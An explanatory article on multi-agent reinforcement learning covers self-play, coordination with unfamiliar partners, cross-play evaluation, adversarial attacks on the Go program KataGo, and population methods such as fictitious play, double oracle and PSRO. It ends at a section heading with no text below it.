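# Open-ended and population-based learning for general multi-agent competence

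## What does it mean to be good at dealing with other agents?

Multi-agent learning is machine learning for settings where several decision-makers share an environment, such as players at a card table, robots in a warehouse or cars at a junction. In self-play, a common training method, a program practises with or against copies of itself. This has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker, but also programs that cooperate almost perfectly with their training partners and fail with anyone else.

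One proposed remedy is to train each agent among a large and varied population of other agents. Open-ended learning is the most ambitious form of this approach, in which training never stops producing new opponents, partners and tasks. The central question is whether variety in the training population produces agents that do well with partners they have never met. Doing well means different things in different kinds of games, and some obvious measures of it are misleading.

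### Learning in a game

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, without being told which actions are right. At each step it observes its environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The action may also change the state of the environment, which is everything about the environment that matters for what happens next. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions based on what it has observed. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (one complete run from start to finish), often with later rewards discounted.

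An environment with several agents is a game in the game-theoretic sense. The agents' actions together determine the next state, and each agent gets its own observation and reward. Often each sees only part of the state, as card players do. A policy's return now depends on what the other agents do, so the policy can't be scored on its own. J(A, B) is the expected return of policy A when it plays with policy B. A best response to B, written BR(B), is a policy that maximizes this return. Policies form a Nash equilibrium if each agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies, so that no agent gains by changing its policy alone.

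Agent A's regret with another agent B is the return that a best response to B would get minus the return that A gets, or J(BR(B), B) − J(A, B). In *ROTATE*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) apply this measure to teamwork and call it cooperative regret. They note that an agent which maximises its average return over a set of teammates also minimises its average regret over them, because the best response's return does not depend on the agent. For teammates that the designer does not know in advance, they propose minimising the largest regret the agent could have with any competent teammate. An agent that has zero regret with every teammate may not exist.

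### Three kinds of game

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and competence means being hard to exploit. The exploitability of a policy is how much it loses against the opponent that is worst for it. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who always shows rock loses 1 point a round to a player who always shows paper. A player who chooses among the three at random, with equal probability, averages 0 against any opponent, so this policy's exploitability is zero. Playing this way requires no knowledge of the opponent, and if two players compute equilibrium policies separately, those policies still form an equilibrium together. But a policy with zero exploitability can still miss points against a weak opponent. Against the player who always shows rock, the random player averages 0 points a round where paper would earn 1, so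 its regret is 1 point a round.

In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same reward, so nobody has a reason to exploit anybody. The danger is that players misunderstand each other, and competence means working well with strangers. Such games often have several equally good equilibria, like everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right, and the result can be worthless if some players follow one equilibrium while others follow another.

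Mixed-motive games fall in between. Drivers all want to avoid a crash, but each also wants to get home first. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting is the best response to either choice. In a single round, an agent that always defects therefore has zero regret towards every possible co-player, but two such agents get 1 each when they could have had 3. Low regret is thus a poor definition of competence in games like this. A competent agent gains for itself without destroying the benefits available to the group. Researchers test for this by placing the agent in groups of unfamiliar co-players, as in the Melting Pot test suite.

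### The same door

A simple cooperative game shows why coordinating with strangers is hard. Two agents face N identical doors, and each picks one without seeing the other's choice. Both score 1 if they pick the same door and 0 otherwise. A pair that trains together settles on one door, say the third, and then scores 1 every time. A second pair, trained separately, also learns to score 1, but because the doors are identical, it is equally likely to have settled on any of them.

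If we take one agent from each pair and have them play together, the chance that both learned door number one is 1/N × 1/N. The same holds for every other door, so the chance that they choose the same door is 1/N. With ten doors, their average score drops from 1 to 0.1, which is what two untrained agents would get by picking at random.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, present the ten-door version with levers, one of which gives a reward of only 0.9 while the other nine give 1. Agents trained by self-play still choose one of the nine, so agents from separate runs match one time in nine and average about 0.11. If they had all pulled the 0.9 lever, the only one they can tell apart from the rest, they would have earned 0.9.

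### Which strangers?

Whether the 0.9 lever is the right choice depends on who the stranger is, and on this point two neighbouring research problems differ.

Ad hoc teamwork is the older problem. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) introduced it in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* with the example of a cyclist who falls in a foreign park. The bystanders share no language and do not know who has a phone or first-aid training, but they must divide up the work at once. The challenge is to build one agent that can join such a team. Its teammates may be old programs that nobody can change, and they may not know they are in a team. They only have to be competent, meaning that each can reach a minimum score on the tasks as a member of some team. To compare two candidates, Stone and colleagues propose drawing a working team at random, removing one member, trying each candidate in the empty place,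 and adding up the scores over many tasks.

Hu and colleagues define zero-shot coordination in terms of how the agents are designed. Several engineers, for instance at rival makers of self-driving cars, build agents separately. The engineers may agree beforehand on a learning rule, but not on the policies it produces. Their agents then meet with no time for further learning. Under this narrow definition, an agent can assume that its partners were trained with the same rule, so the 0.9 lever is the correct choice. The same agent would score nothing with an ad hoc teammate that always pulls the third lever. Many authors now use "zero-shot coordination" more loosely. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a test kit for cooperative agents, applies the term to cooperation with any unseen partner, including humans.

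Repetition also changes what a good agent can do. Suppose that the same two agents choose among ten doors ten times and see each other's last choice. An agent that copies its partner's last choice scores 9.1 points out of 10 on average if the partner never changes doors. Researchers call it in-context adaptation when an agent changes its behaviour within an episode while its network's weights stay fixed. Stone and colleagues observe that the problem becomes complicated when the teammate also adapts. For example, two copiers that start at different doors swap doors every round and never score.

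### Measuring it

Researchers often use three games to test cooperation. In Overcooked, cooks share a small kitchen and earn 20 points for each dish they deliver, usually by taking on complementary roles. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited supply of hints to build five colour stacks in order, for at most 25 points. In Level-Based Foraging, agents on a grid can collect an item only if the skill levels of those standing next to it add up to at least the item's level.

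The easiest test to run in any of these games is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. A researcher runs one training method S times, typically changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance events of a run, and then has every resulting agent play with every other. The scores form an S × S table called the cross-play matrix, where the row gives the agent in the first seat and the column gives the agent in the second. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual definitions, in which the self-play score is the mean of the diagonal and the cross-play score is the mean of all other entries. A large gap means that the agents rely on conventions specific to their own run. In the door game the gap is 1 − 1/N.

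The gap between playing with familiar and unfamiliar partners can be almost as stark in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, then the leading learning method for the game, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 when paired with one another. In one case, an agent hinted one colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

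Agents trained from different seeds probably differ less than agents from independent teams, who would write their own code. Wolski and colleagues checked how much this matters by building 22 variants of one training method, Other-Play, for the cooperative card game Yokai. They discarded the eleven variants that played poorly even in self-play. Agents from the remaining eleven scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from another, a difference well within the statistical error. This is reassuring for the standard practice of testing with partners from different seeds, though it covers only one method and one game.

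Playing with people is a harder test than cross-play. Hu and colleagues recruited twenty players from a board game club and had each play Hanabi with two programs. An agent trained by Other-Play, which randomly relabels the card colours during training so that colour codes are harder to establish, averaged 15.75 points with them. A strong self-play agent averaged only 9.15, although it had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in seed. Good cross-play may be necessary for playing well with humans, as Hu and colleagues believe, but it is not sufficient.

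Because human trials are slow and expensive, most studies use held-out co-players, a fixed set of programs that the agent meets only in the test. The choice of this set can decide the result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked five training methods in an Overcooked kitchen called Counter Circuit by their scores with humans and with several kinds of program. When the test partners were self-play agents, the methods that had ranked first and fourth with humans swapped places. The rank correlation with the human results was 0.10 for self-play agents, 0.60 for programs that imitate human play, and 1.00 for a set the researchers had built to require many different responses. These figures are rough, because with only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking moves the correlation by 0.1, but the reversal at the top is hard to dismiss.

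Even with good test partners, the raw average score misleads, because some partners allow much higher scores than others. Suppose that the best response to a fast cook in Overcooked earns 200 points and the best response to a slow cook earns 40, and that two agents are up for comparison:

| | Best response | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the fast cook | 200 | 100 | 160 |
| With the slow cook | 40 | 40 | 0 |
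| Average raw score | 120 | 70 | 80 |
| Average share of the best response | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Agent Y wins on raw score even though it is useless to one of its two partners. Wang, Zhang and colleagues address this by dividing each score by what a best response would have earned with the same partner: J(agent, partner) / J(best response, partner). A value of 1 means that no agent could have done better with that partner, and every partner counts equally. Using this measure, they found that existing methods did worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones.

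The ratio's denominator is its weakest part because nobody can compute exact best responses in large games. Researchers instead train an agent against each test partner and use its score. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for ad hoc teamwork, reports that agents trained with many partners sometimes outscored this substitute, probably because skills learned with one partner helped with another. Underestimating the best response makes every agent look better than it is, so *JaxAHT* raises each estimate to the best score that any agent reached with that partner. The ratio also needs positive returns. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a random player earns 0, so researchers have to use a difference instead, such as regret or exploitability.

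### Two meanings of "population-based training"

Training an agent against a set of different policies is called population play. Many papers call it population-based training (PBT), but that name also refers to a method for tuning hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that govern how a network learns. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method. Many learners train in parallel, and from time to time a weak learner copies the weights and settings of a stronger one, alters the settings slightly and continues training. The learners need not interact in a game, and the paper also applies the method to machine translation and image generation. *ZSC-Eval* nevertheless lists population play as a form of PBT and cites the 2017 paper for it.

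The confusion matters because the two procedures can work against each other. Replacing weak learners with copies of strong ones tends to make the learners more alike, while population play is useful only to the extent that its members differ. Training with more than one partner does not guarantee that the partners differ. Hu and colleagues also trained a population of agents on Hanabi and got poor cross-play. In hindsight they found this unsurprising, since the approach cannot solve the lever game either, because a population that trains together can settle on one lever just as a pair can.

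## Why is training against copies of oneself not enough?

Self-play has worked very well in two-player zero-sum games. Tesauro's *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* (1994) describes a neural network that started from random weights and learned backgammon only by playing against itself. Given only the raw board position, it reached a strong intermediate level. After Tesauro added some hand-designed inputs, it played almost as well as the world's best humans. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2018) used self-play to master chess, shogi and Go. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses these outputs to look ahead. Training on the self-play games adjusts the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner.

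One advantage of training against a copy is that the opponent is always the right strength. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues explain this in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) using the Elo rating system from chess. In that system, the chance that player v beats player w is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))), where f is a player's rating and α is a positive constant. When v is much stronger than w, this curve is almost flat, so further improvement hardly changes v's chance of winning and the learner has almost nothing to learn from. Against a copy, the chance is one half, where the curve is steepest.

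The other advantage is that an equilibrium policy does not lose on average to any opponent. Suppose that both players have the same options, so that any policy averages 0 against itself. If π is an equilibrium policy, no policy q does better against π than π does, so J(q, π) ≤ J(π, π) = 0. One player's gain is the other's loss, so J(π, q) = −J(q, π) ≥ 0 for every q. A learner that reaches π therefore doesn't need to know whom it will play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) notes that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to such a policy. Training only against the latest copy is not guaranteed to do so.

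### Going round in circles

Self-play relies on the assumption that a policy which beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. In rock-paper-scissors this is false. Suppose a learner starts by always showing rock and, at each step, switches to the best response to its current policy:

| Version | Policy | Against the previous version | Against the version before that |
|---|---|---|---|
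| 1 | Rock | – | – |
| 2 | Paper | Wins | – |
| 3 | Scissors | Wins | Loses |
| 4 | Rock | Wins | Loses |
| 5 | Paper | Wins | Loses |

Version 4 is identical to version 1, but each version beats the one before it, so a researcher who tracked only those results would see steady improvement. The learner also forgets how to beat rock, which version 2 could do and version 3 can't, because by then no training opponent plays rock and there is no reward for beating it.

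Real learning algorithms change the policy in smaller steps, but the same thing happens. If the learner plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, then paper earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a round against it, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.1. The learner shifts towards paper until paper is its most common choice, and then scissors becomes the best response. The learner can keep circling the safe policy of playing all three equally often without settling on it.

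*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) reports this behaviour in a repeated form of rock-paper-scissors, where almost all saved versions of a plain self-play learner alternated between winning and losing. But as a group, the saved versions did surprisingly well against those from more elaborate methods. The learner had discovered rock, paper and scissors early on, and a mixture of the three is an equilibrium, but no single version had kept all three.

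Most games are less extreme. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of the type they study is the sum of a transitive part, in which a single rating decides who wins, and a cyclic part, in which wins against some players come with losses against others. How much the cyclic part matters among strong players is disputed. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) argues that games such as Go have many cycles among average players but become more transitive as skill increases, like a top that is wide in the middle and narrow at the upper end. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape by counting three-way cycles in records of human games from two online platforms. If this picture is right, self-play may cycle between strategies early in training but should do so less later.

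### A hole in a superhuman Go program

The Go program KataGo is a hard test of that hope. It learned through more than 15,000 GPU-days of AlphaZero-style self-play and was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's network while planning its moves but could not see its weights. It practised first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later ones with more search.

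The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass when passing ended the game in the adversary's favour. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. So they trained another adversary against the patched program. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. Even without the patch, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary while using 4,096 visits (search steps) per move, which makes it much stronger than any human. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until late in the game, often until one move before the capture.

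The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. KataGo in turn beats those amateurs, so the three form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, even though KataGo plays far above human level. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer assistance.

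KataGo's copies probably seldom set this trap during training, so it had little occasion to learn the defence. These results do not show that it was cycling between strategies. To teach it the defence, its developer began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary stopped winning, but after further training the adversary won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits.

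Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair again and tried two others. By May 2024 KataGo had more than twice as much practice against the trap, yet a new version of the ring attack beat it in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. They also found an unrelated trick that worked against the December 2023 network. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating positions stops it from taking one back. The adversary using this trick won 91% of games at 512 visits.

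The researchers next tried to fix KataGo by training it and its adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played the latest adversary in 18% of its training games and itself in the rest, and the adversary then trained to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo still beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data included games from every round. But the ninth adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits, after training with only 26% as much compute as KataGo. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of KataGo's training compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096. To a human, all these ring attacks look much the same and are equally easy to stop, but learning to stop one did not reliably help KataGo stop the next. Training an agent against past opponents can therefore keep it from forgetting how to beat them,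 but does not necessarily prepare it for new ones.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small local windows, so it might have trouble recognising large rings. They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a design that relates distant parts of the board directly, and it lost 78% of its games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits.

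That leaves self-play as their leading explanation, but they did not test a comparably strong Go program trained in another way. *DiffFP* (2025) points out that self-play can also stall in games without cycles, when small changes to a policy bring no improvement or the network cannot represent a better policy. KataGo's public training run was still going in June 2025, so newer versions may resist the attacks better.

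### Settling on one convention

In a cooperative game, self-play rewards both copies for staying as they are, because a predictable partner is easy to work with. In a competitive game like rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player can be exploited, which at least pushes the learner to change.

The game of ten identical doors shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that both copies begin by choosing the third door 19% of the time and each of the others 9% of the time, a difference that could come from random starting weights. A choice scores 1 if the other copy makes it too and 0 otherwise, so the third door scores 0.19 on average and every other door scores 0.09. If each update multiplies every door's probability by its average score and rescales the results to add up to 1, the third door's probability rises from 19% to 98% in three updates, passing through 33% and 69%. After that, trying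 another door almost always scores 0, so the copies have no incentive to explore other conventions, and their scores don't reflect the possibility that a stranger might use one.

A wrong expectation about the other player also does more harm when the players share interests than when they compete. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent expects 8 points because it plans for a perfect partner, but it gets 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

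"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" tested agents in five Overcooked kitchens. Pairs of humans played about 16 recorded games in each kitchen. The recordings were split in half, and a separate network was trained to imitate the players in each half. One imitator served as a training partner and the other as a held-out test partner. The paper compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained with the first imitator, and agents trained in a population of three that practised with one another.

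The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with the held-out imitator, they struggled to match even an agent that copied human play. The imitator's clumsiness only partly explains this, because an agent trained directly with that imitator scored much higher. Agents trained with the other imitator came closer to that score than the self-play and population-trained agents did.

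Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with a human imitator did better than the agents trained by self-play and population-based training in three kitchens, and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant over both self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01). This analysis excluded games in which people mostly got in the agent's way or tested its limits. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The effect was weaker than in simulation, perhaps because people, unlike the imitator, can learn an agent's habits and work around them.

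The reported failures look like conventions. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup from it while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents acted as if all traffic for a given task went in one direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

Another possible explanation is that the imitator acts more randomly than a trained agent, so practising with it exposes the learner to more situations, whether or not it resembles a human. Carroll and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because population-based training did not help. But that was a weak test of variety, because the population had only three members, all with the same network design, and training kept replacing the weakest with a variant of the strongest. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that self-play might produce more general habits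 if one agent had to learn many kitchens.

### Repairing self-play without a population

If arbitrary conventions are the problem, it may be possible to prevent them without adding partners. Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced with the lever game, does this by using the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Self-play trains a policy π to maximise J(π, π). Other-Play instead maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all known symmetries φ, where φ(π) is the same policy after relabelling.

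In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry. An agent that always pulls the same 1-point lever now has a partner that pulls one of the nine at random. No symmetry moves the 0.9-point lever, because swapping it with another would change the rewards. Training therefore favours that lever, because it is the only choice that does not depend on an arbitrary label.

In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five card colours, and Other-Play gives each agent its own random rearrangement in every training game. This raised the average cross-play score of the Simplified Action Decoder from 2.52 to 15.32, while the self-play score stayed near 24. Symmetry explained only part of the low cross-play score. Training the network to predict which cards were playable, without Other-Play, raised cross-play to 17.65, and the two changes together raised it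 to 22.07. Some private codes also remained after Other-Play. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that rearranging the colours doesn't change.

Other-Play also needs someone to supply the symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) relaxes the requirement by learning transformations that roughly preserve a policy's score, even if they do not preserve the game exactly. Applying eleven of these to trained Hanabi policies lowered their average Other-Play score only from 23.59 to 23.34.

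*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for symmetries by changing how an agent interprets its partner. The agent assumes that all past actions came from a fixed starting policy, usually one that acts at random, but that all future actions will come from the policy it is learning. If a random player hints that a card is green, the agent learns only that the card is green. Private codes therefore cannot form, but the agent can still plan for a sensible partner.

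In a small cooperative game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points if he is right, loses 10 if he is wrong, and gets 0.5 if he declines to guess. Alice can switch on a light for free, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Pairs trained by self-play turn the light into a code and earn 10. When Alice and Bob come from different training runs, they earn 10 about half the time and lose 10 otherwise. With Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats the light as a random act, so guessing is worth 0 on average and he declines. Alice then shows him the pet, because that is worth 10 − 5 = 5, while using the light is worth 0.5 and ending the game is worth 1. The pair earns 5 even if they trained separately.

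The procedure can be repeated. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as those of a level-1 agent, which shares useful facts and avoids bad moves, and so on upwards. In two-player Hanabi the average scores were:

| Training method | With itself | With agents from other runs | With an imitator of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
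| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The first row mixes several network designs, so it is not strictly comparable with the rest. Level 1 scores about three points lower when paired with itself, which is roughly what an agent loses by playing without conventions, and it loses almost nothing when paired with agents from other runs. Hu and colleagues prove that a given starting policy leads to only one result when the amount of randomness in the agent's choices is fixed. Independent designers can therefore arrive at matching agents if they agree on the starting policy and the number of levels.

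The proof also requires players to take turns. In the door game, where both choose at once, Off-Belief Learning is the same as self-play and can settle on any door. Designers can avoid this by treating one player as moving first, with the move hidden from the other, but they then have to agree on the order, which may change the resulting policy. The method's score of 16.76 with the human imitator is also still about seven points below its score with agents from other runs. Hu and colleagues point out that people often adapt to each other and establish new conventions during a game, which their method leaves out.

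## How does training against a population work?

A learner that plays only against its latest copy can forget how to beat earlier ones. The simplest fix is to keep the earlier copies and continue training against them. Fictitious play, the double oracle algorithm and Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) all do this, but they differ in which opponents they keep and how often the learner plays each one.

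### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, two players repeat the same game many times. In each round, each player chooses the best response to how often the other has used each move so far. The resulting strategy for each player is the average of their moves over all rounds, not their last move.

Suppose both players start with rock. Paper is the best response to rock, and it is still the best response after one rock and one paper. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors are equally good. If the players switch moves whenever there is a tie, they play rock once, paper twice, and then scissors, rock and paper three times each. The moves keep cycling in this order, but after 19 rounds each player has played 7 rocks, 6 papers and 6 scissors, and a best response to this mix earns only 1/19 of a point a round. If the players stay with their current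 move at a tie, the runs grow longer. After 19 rounds each player has played 10 rocks, 3 papers and 6 scissors, and a best response earns 4/19 of a point a round.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average approaches an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, but it can do so very slowly. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the classical guarantee that after t rounds, the distance from equilibrium is at most proportional to t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where m and n are the numbers of moves. With ten moves each, halving this bound takes 2^18, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was t^(−1/2), which would require only four times as many rounds. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted this in 2014 for players who break ties in the worst possible way. Wang then found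 a game with ten moves each that has no ties after the first step and still needs about eight times as many rounds to halve the distance. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that the power of t can be as close to zero as one likes, even without ties.

Fictitious play does not always converge outside zero-sum games. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) notes that it converges when both players want the same thing, but that Lloyd Shapley found a two-player game, with three moves each, in which it does not. Even when it converges in a cooperative game, the equilibrium may be a convention that unfamiliar partners do not share.

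### Double oracle

Fictitious play gives every past round the same weight, including early mistakes. The double oracle algorithm, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published in 2003, chooses the weights by solving a smaller game. Each player starts with a short list of policies. The algorithm computes an equilibrium of the game in which players may use only the policies on their lists. Then an "oracle", which is any procedure that returns a best response, finds each player's best policy in the full game against the other's equilibrium mixture. The algorithm adds these policies to the lists and repeats.

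*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) explains why this process must end. If both best responses are already on the lists, neither player can gain by deviating, so the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. Otherwise at least one list grows, which can happen only finitely many times because a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies.

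The algorithm can need an enormous number of rounds, though. Zhang and Sandholm describe a game in which two players each pick a number and the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The best response to 0 is 1, the best response to 1 is 2, and so on. If players choose their number through 20 yes-or-no choices, they have 1,048,576 numbers to pick from. Starting from 0, the algorithm goes through every number, although the solution is to pick the highest. Zhang and Sandholm add that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds have been enough for strong play, even in very large games.

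### Policy-Space Response Oracles

In a game like poker or StarCraft, nobody can list all the policies or compute an exact best response. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact oracle with reinforcement learning and allowed any rule for weighting the existing policies. Their algorithm, PSRO, repeats four steps:

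1. Play the existing policies against one another and record the average scores in a payoff table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which choosing a policy counts as one move, and solve it. The solution is a mixture, which gives each policy a probability.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from this mixture. The opponents no longer learn, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem.
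4. Add the new policy to the population.

In rock-paper-scissors, with an equilibrium as the solution and a population that contains only rock, the steps go like this:

| Round | Population | Solution | Best response | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | None better than the rest | 0 |

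In the third round no policy earns more than 0, so the algorithm can stop. Plain self-play also finds scissors, but then switches to rock. PSRO keeps all three and computes how often to play each.

Changing the mixture in step 2 turns PSRO into other algorithms. Training only against the newest finished policy gives the circling sequence of best responses, and training against all earlier policies equally often gives fictitious play. With two players, an equilibrium mixture gives double oracle.

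An equilibrium mixture can leave out some policies, so the learner gets no practice against them. In round 2 above, for example, the mixture never plays rock. Lanctot and colleagues therefore tested mixtures that give every policy at least a small probability.

They also measured whether population training helps agents with unfamiliar co-players. In their laser-tag game, two agents with a limited view move around a map and earn a point for each tag. The comparison used a faster approximation of PSRO, in which ten levels of policies train at the same time, each against a mixture from its own and lower levels. The table shows the two players' combined scores when they come from the same training run and from different ones:

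| Map | Independent learners, same run | Independent learners, different runs | Population, same run | Population, different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 28.20 | 26.63 |
| Small 3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 27.00 | 23.45 |
| Small 4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 18.72 | 15.90 |

On the last map, independent learners lost 72% of their score when paired with an unfamiliar co-player, while population-trained agents lost 15%. Training with five levels instead of ten worked almost as well, with a loss of 16%. This is good evidence that practice against a mixture reduces dependence on one co-player. But the unfamiliar agents had gone through the same kind of population training, so the test is little evidence of how the agents would do with people or with programs of another design. In two other games on similar maps, where agents gathered apples or walked to a destination, even independent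 learners lost almost none of their score with unfamiliar co-players.

Lanctot and colleagues then compared PSRO with a neural version of fictitious play in Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards. Fictitious play ended with lower exploitability, while PSRO won more from a fixed set of computer opponents. They suggest that PSRO's policies learned to recognise weak opponents and adapt to them during a game, which made the policies somewhat easier to exploit.

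### From the best agent to the best population

When every policy loses to some other policy, it makes little sense to ask which is best, so Balduzzi and colleagues propose measuring whole populations. They write φ(v, w) for how well agent v does against agent w, for example v's chance of winning minus one half. The transitive part of a game has the form f(v) − f(w) for some rating f. In the cyclic part, every agent's wins and losses cancel out over all possible agents.

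In a transitive game, training against any opponent pushes the learner in the same direction, towards a higher rating. In a game with a cyclic part, the direction depends on the opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues represent this with a "gamescape", in which each agent's scores against the population are the coordinates of a point. Against rock, paper and scissors in that order, rock scores (0, −1, 1), paper (1, 0, −1) and scissors (−1, 1, 0). The gamescape is the triangle with these three points as corners, filled in by mixtures of the three policies. Adding a second copy of scissors doesn't change its shape. In a purely transitive game, the gamescape is a line.

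Two populations can be compared by having one player choose a mixture from the first and another player choose a mixture from the second. The relative population performance is the first player's average score when both choose optimally. Suppose one side may use only rock and paper, while the other may use all three moves. The first side does best by playing rock one third of the time and paper two thirds, but it loses 1/3 of a point a round on average. If it adds scissors, its score rises to 0. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a population whose gamescape contains another's does at least as well as the other against any third population, so enlarging the gamescape is a form of progress that can't cycle.

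Many new behaviours are just different ways to lose, so they aren't worth adding to the population. Effective diversity counts only differences between agents that an equilibrium of the population would use. It is the sum of p_i × p_j × max(φ(i, j), 0) over all ordered pairs, where p_i is agent i's probability in that equilibrium. For rock, paper and scissors, with 1 point for a win, three of the nine ordered pairs are wins and each has probability 1/9, so the effective diversity is 1/3. For rock and paper alone it is 0, because the equilibrium plays only paper.

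Their algorithm for raising this number, rectified Nash response, takes each agent that the equilibrium uses and trains it only against the agents it already beats or ties with. In rock-paper-scissors, this pushes the three agents outwards from the middle of the triangle. Training each one against the agent that beats it would pull them inwards, because rock, for example, would become more like scissors to beat paper. The method fails when every agent has its own narrow weakness, because it then keeps producing specialists that can each beat only one opponent.

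Balduzzi and colleagues tested the rectified method in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each spread ten coins over three areas and whoever puts more coins in an area wins it. For the same number of oracle calls, it produced stronger populations than PSRO with either an equilibrium or an equal mixture. The last agent from self-play did worst, but the population of all agents produced during self-play slightly outperformed both standard versions of PSRO. At least in this game, much of the benefit seems to come from keeping old agents.

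A population can also contain an equilibrium policy and still include few of the game's strategies. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of adding a move to a game that always forces a tie. Using that move is an equilibrium policy, but a player who can do nothing else can't take advantage of a weak opponent. Even after training a good population, someone still has to decide which member to use against an unfamiliar opponent.

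### How many policies does a population need?

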